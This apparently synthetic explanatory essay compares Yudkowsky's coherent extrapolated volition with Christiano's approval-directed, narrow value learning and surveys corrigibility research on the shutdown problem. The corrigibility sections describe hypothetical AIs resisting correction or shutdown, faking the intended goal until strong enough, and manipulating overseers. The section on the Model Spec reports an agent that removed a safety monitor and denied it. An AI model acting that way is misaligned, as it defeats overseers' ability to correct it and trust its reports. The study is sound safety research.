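# MIRI and Paul Christiano on extrapolated volition, short-term approval and corrigibility

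## Coherent extrapolated volition as the final goal for a superintelligence

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed final goal for an extremely powerful AI. It was published in 2004 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. Under CEV, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, wherever those wishes agree. Paul Christiano, who led work on language-model alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, has defended the more modest aim of building AI that helps people with what they want now, keeps them in control and leaves the deeper questions for later.

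Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people actually want from them. A superintelligence is a mind far better than any human at practically every kind of thinking. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers across its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Much early theory pictured a superintelligence as a machine that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Present-day systems get their behaviour from training. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy examples of what people do. In reinforcement learning, it tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards those that received more reward.

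### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an example in which a man named Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

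The case is easy because the better-informed Fred differs so little from the real one. Yudkowsky then imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who is asked a harder question, what the code of a superintelligence should look like. Fred would need years of schooling, new skills and answers to moral questions he has never met, and different versions of that education would lead him to different answers. So the AI needs an explicit procedure for estimating Fred's volition from facts about his mind. Yudkowsky called the first version of this procedure the initial dynamic, because it may rewrite or replace itself once it has computed what people would want in its place.

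He used four phrases to describe the changes it should make to a person. "Knew more" covers the example of the boxes, and means correcting Fred's false belief and seeing what he then picks. "Thought faster" covers solutions Fred has not reached yet. Suppose Fred plans to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, he would predictably prefer a method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

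Extrapolating what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were" is a bolder step than correcting factual mistakes, because it can give one of a person's real desires priority over another. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up that reason. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred were reduced, as he hopes, he would recoil from the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, even though both the hatred and the hope are really his. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky had the procedure work out which of Fred's desires he would want it to count before working out what Fred wants.

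The phrase "had grown up farther together" requires the procedure to model people arguing with and influencing each other, because Fred would form different opinions among friends and opponents than he would alone in a padded cell.

Extrapolating someone's volition involves guesswork about minds, and Yudkowsky offered three measures, which he called ad hoc, of how shaky a guess is. Spread is unpredictability. For example, perhaps the most anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. Fred's preference for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as someone opened the boxes. His preference for sparing Steve is at a medium distance, and he might need a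 good deal of persuading. At a long distance, the present person finds the result incomprehensible, as when a remote future self values cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody alive could follow.

### Weighing wishes against each other

For Yudkowsky, coherence is agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, and it depends on more than how many people agree. Agreement counts for more when the people who share it feel strongly or have a settled philosophy behind them, and muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula for this weighting.

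Coherent extrapolated volition needs little consensus to rule out one narrow kind of future, but a great deal to push humanity into one, and more still as distance and spread grow. If our remote future selves have an 80% probability of prizing cheesecake, Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This asymmetry makes sense as a precaution, because a mistaken push rules out nearly every other kind of future, while a mistaken veto rules out only one.

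When the wishes are too chaotic to read, the young AI must not guess. It leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If humanity as a whole has no readable volition, Yudkowsky wanted the entire attempt to fail "visibly and safely". He also allowed for a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or veto it. Neither the judge nor the programmers may edit that outcome: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Whether an AI would allow itself to be switched off (its corrigibility) is a separate problem.

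### Why not simply do what people ask?

Yudkowsky had two different complaints about aiming an AI at present wishes or approval. One is technical. Programmers use a signal as a stand-in for what they want, and a strong enough optimiser finds an easier way to get the signal. An AI built around a reward button that users press when it pleases them may go on to fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers for total reward. One trained to make humans smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces. These examples don't favour CEV in particular, since a botched CEV could go wrong in the same way. Yudkowsky himself ranked this engineering problem as harder than choosing the goal.

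Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the engineering is perfect: "The other plans I hear proposed would fail even if they succeeded." People ask for things they will predictably regret. Under CEV, the AI would predict that regret, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". People also change their minds about right and wrong, and he thought these changes were on the whole for the better. In 2004 many Americans could still remember segregated buses. He guessed that some practice we now consider normal, maybe keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school, will look just as bad to our descendants. An AI that served present approval would help to keep that practice going. His later article on the explanatory site Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, makes the same point with the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence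 to arrange glorious deaths in battle.

Writing down a list of good principles does not avoid this problem. Human motivation can be modelled crudely as a sum U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + …, with one term for each of a few hundred drives. Programmers who try to copy ten of them into a machine get V₁ to V₁₀, each slightly wrong, and nothing for U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. The machine will then sacrifice any amount of the missing terms for a small gain in the ten it has, for example by taking away people's liberty to keep them from harm.

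Yudkowsky knew that the sum is a fiction, because humans do not maximise expected utility. He wrote this in *Collective Volition*, a message to a mailing list (Yudkowsky, 2004). CEV is therefore based on what extrapolated humanity would decide, which is a broader question than what it would want. In the same message, he explained that an AI should not treat human preferences as a score to maximise, because it could raise the score by altering people until their preferences were easy to satisfy.

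An AI built this way may overrule the people it serves, and Yudkowsky warned about this in the 2004 essay. He wrote that in everyday life, someone helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He argued that humans extrapolate too unreliably and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good.

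Yudkowsky then exempted genies from the everyday rule against meddling. He thought a genie that warns Fred his wish is deadly, then grants it anyway when Fred insists, was hardly better than a bullet. But the case against human meddling rests on the skill and motives of whoever does the extrapolating, so a machine that humans build should be exempt only if both are shown to be good enough. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this, since he intended to trust a design only as far as he could see it work. Narrow value learning, which Christiano favours, has an AI learn the aims people are pursuing now and help with them, and so holds machines much closer to the everyday rule.

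### What Yudkowsky called obsolete

People keep repeating the story that Yudkowsky abandoned CEV within days of writing it up. An earlier version of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, said that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. The entry had rightly dropped that claim by April 2026.

After two days, Yudkowsky wrote, "This essay is already obsolete!" He had found that he was conflating CEV as a starting procedure, used to find out what humanity wants done, with CEV as a "Nice Place To Live", a lasting arrangement with background rules for everybody. A place to live may well need compromise between factions, but a starting procedure that relies on compromise could get stuck, because people would have to compromise on how to stop compromising. So he moved the rules about coherence and influence, including the easy veto, out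 of the required core. They could stay in the starting procedure only if they did not get in the way of adopting better ones.

That is a real change to the proposal, and he added that for all he knew he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. He did not scrap it, and the later Arbital page still describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, for anyone extremely confident that they can align one on such a complicated target.

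### Divergence and extortion

CEV is only useful if improved humans would agree on something worth having. Yudkowsky expected them to, because many disagreements come from factual mistakes, bad reasoning, or impulses people would rather not have, and extrapolation is supposed to remove all of these. He also argued that the wishes of groups who hate each other, such as Israelis and Palestinians, cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This second argument doesn't show how much agreement would remain once the mistakes were gone.

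The AI is not supposed to force agreement where people's wishes fail to converge. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" describes the parts of an extrapolated volition the AI should act on, and that it should keep options open elsewhere. He later gave the example that nearly everyone, however much they learned, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

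On Arbital, Yudkowsky advised suspecting and rethinking the definition of volition if the procedure finds no agreement even about the paperclips. But he warned that after a dozen attempts, the version that passes is probably just the first one whose remaining flaws nobody can see. In 2004 he had been willing to do little more than let the system vary how far it extrapolates and try two orders of evaluation, with a Last Judge checking the result.

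This means CEV does not have to create a consensus where none exists, but the existing consensus might cover little beyond emergencies. That might have suited Yudkowsky, who guessed in 2004 that people would want "emergency first aid" from the system and would want to decide their own futures.

Writers still disagree about how much people would converge. Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argued that the vast majority of humans, including dictators, would on reflection want a world of flourishing beings, though he acknowledged that people might diverge radically from each other. Commenters replied that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake, and that a zealot's wish for a populated hell might outlast the belief in God that first supported it.

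The argument continued the next month in the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), where one commenter suggested that kindness may be an acquired taste, like beer. People who dislike beer have no good reason to acquire the taste, and people who have acquired it are glad they did. Both are content on reflection and differ only in their histories. If kindness works the same way, more knowledge will not lead everyone to the same values. Another commenter replied that such differences mostly show people failing to rethink old conclusions in the light of new ones. Nobody had data, and one participant openly guessed that around 1% of people have more sadism than empathy.

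Under some bargaining rules, 1% would be enough to lose everything. On the later page, Yudkowsky had appealed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party gets a share of influence and can use most of it on the issue it cares about most. This protects minorities, so a few people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could prevail over a majority that hardly cares. But bargaining needs a fallback in case the parties reach no deal, and in Bostrom's original version it is a lottery that makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg objected to the parliamentary version in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), and Yudkowsky worked through the objection in a note he added to his page that year.

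Suppose 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone but themselves, and that for an ordinary person heaven is worth +1, an empty future 0 and hell −100. With no deal, an ordinary person faces at best a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, for an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty future. The malicious 1% can therefore demand that every resource go to their purposes in exchange for not building hell, and everyone else does better by agreeing.

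The lottery causes the damage, and other rules avoid it. As one repair, Cederborg suggested counting a preference about Steve only if it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of counting it. The veto rules of 2004 would probably have blocked the extortion too, given how strongly the other 99% object, but Yudkowsky had moved those rules out of the core. In the 2023 addition to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and drew a harsher conclusion than it strictly required. He said that anyone who cannot reliably spot such a flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that CEV was probably never a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt.

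A selfish majority is harder to deal with than a malicious few. In 2004 Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that most people's extrapolated wishes would permit anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to add a bill of rights because he thought fixing the outcome beforehand would make the exercise a farce. He later accepted a limited check, a yes-or-no vote on the result decided by the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the vote was no, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out whatever parts of people would disregard others if they had unchecked power, and a second no would shut the AI down.

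### A goal for the second AI

By then Yudkowsky had stopped recommending CEV for a first attempt. It is an open-ended mission that the AI carries out by itself, and it involves recursion. Terms like "know more" are also so loaded that the AI would first have to learn what people mean by them, so CEV would require a system for understanding intentions, which would in turn require a system for learning goals. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, was at most twenty years away, he thought it wiser to start with a Task AGI, which carries out limited tasks people give it. Its makers would use it for some "pivotal act" large enough to remove the immediate danger. A second AI could then pursue CEV, as everyone would have agreed in advance.

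Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists several reasons a Task AGI might be easier to make safe. It can check with its users before and during a job. The job ends after a bounded amount of effort, so the machine needs only enough power to finish it. Curing cancer without killing the patients is difficult to specify, but plausibly less difficult than specifying everything humans value. The page estimates that the task-directed approach reduces the difficulty only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". However, the users face a constant temptation, because they control the machine's power for as long as they give it orders. With CEV, the temptation falls mainly on the people who build the machine, before it runs.

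Arbital classifies Task AGI as a narrow form of value learning, along with Christiano's proposals, so for the first powerful AI, the choice between Yudkowsky's approach and Christiano's was not simply one between CEV and narrow help. In the discussion beneath that Arbital page, they compared two machines that take direction from people, one that asks a human for instructions and one that mostly predicts what the human would have said. Christiano thought that asking added little safety and had serious drawbacks, while Yudkowsky thought it could make the problem a lot easier.

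## Christiano's alternative: AI that serves short-term preferences

Many researchers want to build an AI that learns what a person wants and helps them get it, but Christiano thought they meant quite different things by this. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he described two ends of a spectrum. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns someone's very long-term preferences well enough that it could keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted if humanity disappeared. It might spend years on subgoals the person would never have picked, because it expects those subgoals to serve the person's real wishes better. CEV is at this end of the spectrum.

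In narrow value learning, the AI learns what the person is trying to do now. It might learn that you want an appointment on Tuesday and don't want to inconvenience anyone, or that you want to fix a particular bug without creating new problems. It can correct mistakes that you would recognise as mistakes, so it could tell Fred that the diamond is in box B. It doesn't swap your short-term goals for wildly different ones in the name of your long-term values. (*What is narrow value learning?* uses the term for something more limited: getting the behaviour we want in one narrow domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances.)

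Christiano thought it unclear how to achieve the ambitious goal even with unlimited computing power. A computer that could predict everything you do would still have to work out which of your actions reflect what you want and which are mistakes. People also give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he suspected that in many of these cases there is no single thing they want. The AI would then have to extend these muddled preferences to population ethics (how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people), to which creatures matter, and to technologies nobody has foreseen. A narrow learner also runs into inconsistency, but it only has to do as well as a human would, plus make any changes people would reliably accept as improvements.

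### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano uses the term act-based agent for an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the AI itself. The overseer is the human, or the human with AI help, whose judgement guides the agent. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes one such design, with an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each possible action a, Arthur estimates the rating R(a), from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)]. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything in practice, so he can oversee many Arthurs.

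Suppose Hugh has a worrying symptom and keeps putting off seeing a doctor. If Arthur explains the risk honestly, Hugh has a 60% chance of going. If Arthur invents an alarming test result, the chance is 95%. An agent whose only goal is to get Hugh to a doctor would lie. Arthur instead estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action. If the estimates are 0.8 for the honest explanation and 0.1 for the lie, Arthur explains honestly, even though Hugh is then less likely to see a doctor.

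Arthur also has no direct reason to tamper with the ratings. Suppose Hugh normally rates plain speech 0.6 and flattery 0.5, but flattery would put him in a good mood and raise every rating he gives by 0.2. An agent that wants the highest rating it can get will flatter him, because flattery gets 0.7 and plain speech gets 0.6. Arthur compares the two actions under the same beliefs about Hugh's mood, so plain speech rates 0.1 higher whatever those beliefs are.

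In the doctor example, honesty gets the higher rating only if Hugh understands what Arthur is doing. If he doesn't realise that the test result is fake, he may rate the lie highly, and an agent that searches hard for high ratings will tend to find actions like that. Christiano's remedy was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well. Arthur would then not look for gaps in Hugh's understanding, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent like this without goal-directed behaviour returning.

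Christiano was more worried about agents produced by a blind search, in which designers select for behaviour with little insight into how the agent works inside. Such an agent might earn high approval in every test and then pursue something else, just as humans do not reliably maximise reproduction even though evolution selected them for it. He thought people were unlikely to build AI this way. The training of today's large models resembles that search more than he expected, which makes his remedy harder to apply.

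The words "at length" already idealise Hugh, because in Christiano's most concrete version he understands the situation and has a few hours to decide on his rating. This is a little of what Yudkowsky called "knew more" and "thought faster". It also answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint about smiles and reward buttons, since nobody who thought about it for a few hours would approve of filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Christiano kept the period short on purpose, because someone who thought for a very long time would be much more likely to stop caring about the real world or come to believe that they were living in a simulation.

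Hugh has to rate actions carefully. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so he crosses. If Hugh gives 0 to a fatal crossing but at least 0.995 to waiting, whether or not the bridge would have collapsed, Arthur waits. So in this design Hugh, rather than Arthur, has to weigh the possible consequences.

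This design limits Arthur's ability. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh would think are strong, whereas a good chess program plays moves that actually are. The quality of his decisions is therefore limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is weaker. Christiano suggested some ways around this. Hugh could rate the small steps of Arthur's thinking, such as which line of play to explore next, and billions of well-judged steps might add up to far better chess than Hugh could play. Arthur could also advise Hugh on how to be a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor himself.

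In return, Christiano expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does lazy work and somebody notices, while a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. This is plausible for careless ratings, but less so for rating errors that Arthur can exploit, like Hugh's high rating for the fake test result.

### Plans no human would think of

Christiano himself raised a serious objection to the narrow approach and gave three replies to it. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want to use those plans. Fixing errors that people easily recognise isn't enough to produce them.

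Christiano argues that people have plenty of clear instrumental goals, which help with almost anything else they might want. They want to stay in effective control of their AI systems, to acquire resources and influence, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals and needn't fall far behind a rival that pursues goals of its own, yet whatever it gained would stay under human control. I think a trustee is a fair comparison, since a trustee can look after money without knowing what the heir will spend it on.

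The difficulty is deciding what counts as "control". Christiano thought an AI could learn a robust concept of control without resolving the cases people disagree about, because it could keep collecting data and asking its users as circumstances changed. But a capable assistant will meet hard cases early. If it chooses which three options you see and can predict which one you will pick, you still make the decision, but it has largely determined the outcome. People disagree about whether you are still in control in that case, so the AI would have to ask its users before it had influenced their answer.

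Christiano also suggested that AI could help people deliberate. An AI that can't infer what you want for the distant future may still know enough about your immediate aims to catch errors in your reasoning, since those errors interfere with those aims. He would also give you plenty of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools. An outcome could then be defined as valuable to the extent that you would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation.

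This is very close to extrapolated volition. The corrected errors and extra time correspond to "knew more" and "thought faster", and the advisers partly correspond to "had grown up farther together". But Christiano's version starts from one person instead of all of humanity, and that person can actually deliberate and then make the decision. He also allowed for hypothetical deliberation. If the AI only predicts where the person's deliberation would lead and acts on that, it is doing ambitious value learning again, with the same uncertainty about which version of the person to trust. It also isn't obvious what counts as an error. An AI could point out to Fred that his stated reason for killing Steve is false, but to treat his hatred as a mistake, it would need a view about which of his desires should take priority.

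His remaining reply was that people with AI assistants might form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, in which case help with short-term goals would be enough. This assumes that people and their assistants can together plan about as well as a machine working alone, and that safe help with each part of a plan makes the whole plan safe. Christiano tried to make both assumptions true with iterated distillation and amplification, which repeatedly combines copies of an agent into a stronger system and trains a new agent to imitate that system. He claimed only that narrow value learning would make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, and admitted that nobody yet understood the connection very well.

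### Painting all the cars pink

In another discussion on Arbital, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how to keep an AI from doing harm while it carries out a task. In Christiano's example, a user tells an act-based AI to "paint all the cars pink". The AI treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user wants the cars painted, but also wants to avoid huge side effects. Christiano wanted a human to reject plans with huge side effects, so that the AI would learn to avoid them. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be easy to learn and wanted researchers to solve such problems themselves.

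Christiano argued that how hard these things are to learn is an empirical question, and that hand-coding has a poor track record compared with learning. He also argued that turning them into learning problems makes vague philosophical issues precise and lets researchers postpone work that better learning systems might later do for them. He was willing to consider something like Yudkowsky's approach later, once everything was set up as a learning problem and people could see which parts were especially hard.

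Yudkowsky replied that the experiment might not settle anything in time. If simple systems misbehaved, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix it, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure the world would last until then. If they behaved perfectly, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were just like the training problems, and "you're not testing the mission-critical part of the assumption." He also thought he and Christiano disagreed about how likely people are "to die like squirrels" if they rely on a system they don't understand. He didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

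Yudkowsky was right that success on familiar cases is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. But a hand-written rule against side effects has the same problem, because researchers can only test it on weaker systems too. Yudkowsky's approach has the advantage only if researchers understand the rule well enough to know why it would keep working.

As of 2026, OpenAI trains its models towards written guidance. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes guidance on side effects that favours reversible actions, keeps actions in proportion to the goal and reduces bad surprises. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, much the same problem that worried Yudkowsky.

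### The Model Spec of October 2026

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the model should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value.

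Much of this matches the narrow approach. The model starts from what someone is trying to do and uses the context to fill in what they left unsaid. In its March account of the earlier Spec, OpenAI had also rejected the ambitious aim fairly directly. It explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it doesn't want models to pursue it autonomously.

The new Spec also addresses the choice between present and idealised wishes, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI wants a model that neither "optimizes for immediate approval" nor "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, it can tell someone who is about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But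 it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

On this point OpenAI's rule is stricter than Christiano's basic design, in which Arthur acts on a prediction of Hugh's considered judgement and asks Hugh himself only when he expects Hugh to approve of being asked. OpenAI's rule is closer to Yudkowsky's rule for human friends, which lets Fred make the final decision once he has heard the argument.

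Other parts of the Spec go beyond serving the user's short-term preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The model must also consider foreseeable harm, the circumstances of other people it affects, and relevant social norms. A narrow learner would respect these things only as far as its overseer cared about them. The whole arrangement could be called narrow if OpenAI counts as the overseer, but then the preferences that come first are the company's, not the user's.

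The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company admits its models do not yet fully reflect it. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that only a week before the update, OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

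## Whether an AI that learns human preferences would accept correction

Christiano's approach keeps people in control only if the AI goes on accepting their corrections as it becomes more capable. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and a colleague argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist correction. Two years later, Christiano made his main case that the AI would keep accepting it.

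MIRI's paper "Corrigibility" lists four requirements for a corrigible AI. It must tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help them. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it must repair it or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other systems, so any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

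Suppose an AI maximises a utility function U, and its programmers realise they should have given it a different one, U*. If they make the change, the AI will pursue U* from then on. But it now judges that future by U, so it rates the change as a loss. Even if it understands that the programmers always meant U*, it still chooses by U. It also has a reason to act as if it already pursued U* until it is strong enough to stop them from changing it.

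In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objected that this kind of argument needs more premises than its supporters usually give. Survival may help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals overall. For example, an agent that also cares about respecting people's preferences might let them switch it off. This is a fair criticism of the claim that resistance is nearly inevitable. But Soares and colleagues were trying to solve the problem of how to give a machine such a goal and make it strong enough to prevail over the machine's other goals.

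### Penalties and uncertainty

Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy of subtracting points for deception, for blocking the button and so on, because the AI would still gain from misleading its programmers. It would look for ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside the definition of "deception". They thought building a machine that runs this search was a mistake, even if the search would probably fail. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

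Another remedy is to leave the AI unsure of its goal, so that it has to learn from people. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI will try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist being turned off to stop it drugging them. It treats the programmers' dissatisfaction as information about what satisfies people, when they mean that satisfaction was the wrong goal.

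Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. In this model, an AI that is trying to maximise a person's utility, but is uncertain what that utility is, will let the person switch it off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this result assumes the AI is already trying to serve the person's utility. The AI in the drug example does not have that goal.

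Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an even worse outcome, in which a very capable AI that treats its programmers as a source of information about its goal might take them apart to learn everything they could tell it, then carry on without them. The "hard problem" is to build an AI that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished system whose method of learning from people may itself be wrong. Arbital suggests that this attitude might have a simple core, which would be the same even if aliens were building the AI.

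### What should shutdown be worth?

Soares and colleagues then turned to a much smaller problem, a single shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. The programmers have a possibly flawed utility function for normal work, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into one function that meets five conditions:

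1. The agent shuts down if they press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest way to combine U_N and U_S is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent gets utility s for shutting down after a press and can choose among three first actions.

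| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 50% | 5 + 0.5s |
| Manipulate people to prevent a press | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1s |
| Manipulate people to cause a press | 9 | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9s |

Preventing the press beats the default action if s is below 7.75, and causing it beats the default if s is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that such thresholds exist whenever the agent can give up some utility to change the chance of a press. An agent that wants its button pressed is also dangerous, because it may do harm to frighten people into pressing it.

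The agent leaves the button alone between the two thresholds, but this range is fragile. If manipulation reduces the agent's utility by only 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. The range also moves as the agent's prospects change. If good luck raises the value of normal work from 10 to 20, an agent that gets 10 for shutting down will start to resist shutdown.

The next idea, a variation on a technique of Armstrong's, was to adjust the payment automatically. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

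f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term compensates the agent for the work it loses, and the second cancels the value the agent expects from shutting down. In the example, the default action is now worth 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and each manipulative action is worth 9, so the agent chooses the default action and shuts down if somebody presses the button.

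The correction also removes any reason the agent has to make other machines obey the button. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Software that responds to shutdown commands gives a U_N of 10, while software that ignores them is slightly easier to write and gives 10.01. If somebody presses the button and the machinery keeps going, U_S falls by 1,000. The correction adds 1,000 back, so the agent expects 10.01 whether or not the button is pressed, and it writes the software that ignores the button.

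The correction also makes the agent behave as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange gambles. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

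Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the gambling. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an attempt by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, in which the agent reasons as though nothing had caused the button press. The agent then gains nothing by linking the button to the coin, but it may misjudge the real world, where the press does have causes. The machinery problem looked harder to fix, because compensating the agent is central to the method. The 2015 paper left the shutdown problem unsolved.

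MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares later wished they had called the "shutdown problem" something like the "preference-learning problem". They say this in the online notes to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which are reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. A button press gives the AI one yes-or-no answer about what people want. An AI that learns preferences from many such answers can go wrong in similar ways. It might disable its own learning, manipulate people into giving answers that are easy to satisfy, or predict what it will eventually learn and then ignore anyone who objects.

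A later paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proves that no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a broad class of problems if the agent simply maximises its total discounted reward. It proposes using several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety functions have ruled out certain actions. Another later paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected all updates, so the agent gains nothing by rejecting them. This meets four of the conditions, and an extension addresses the one about building other agents.

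In tests with navigation puzzles and code-writing language models, *Corrigibility Transformation* found that systems with such goals accepted shutdown and changes of goal while still performing well. This is progress on a problem that had no good solution in 2015, though none of the systems tested could outwit its programmers.

### Turning off because the overseer wants it

Christiano thought that an act-based agent didn't need such carefully balanced incentives. In his 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, he argued that the agent would turn off when the overseer pressed the button simply because the overseer wanted it to. If the overseer doesn't want the agent to protect its current goals from change, it has no reason to do so.

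Thorstad's example of this kind of preference is his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but that doesn't determine what it prefers once its owner has told it to drop it. Thorstad uses the example to question a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its button will try to prevent the press. One condition is that the agent cares only about the resulting prospects and not about whether it has tampered with the button. An act-based agent doesn't meet that condition if its overseer objects to tampering.

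The agent might be wrong about what its overseer wants, but Christiano argued that it doesn't need a very accurate model of a person to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be deceived. Yudkowsky had suggested that such predictions only seem easy to humans. Christiano disagreed because he thought recognising that a plan misleads someone should be much easier than inventing the plan. He also expected the agent's predictions to improve as it became smarter.

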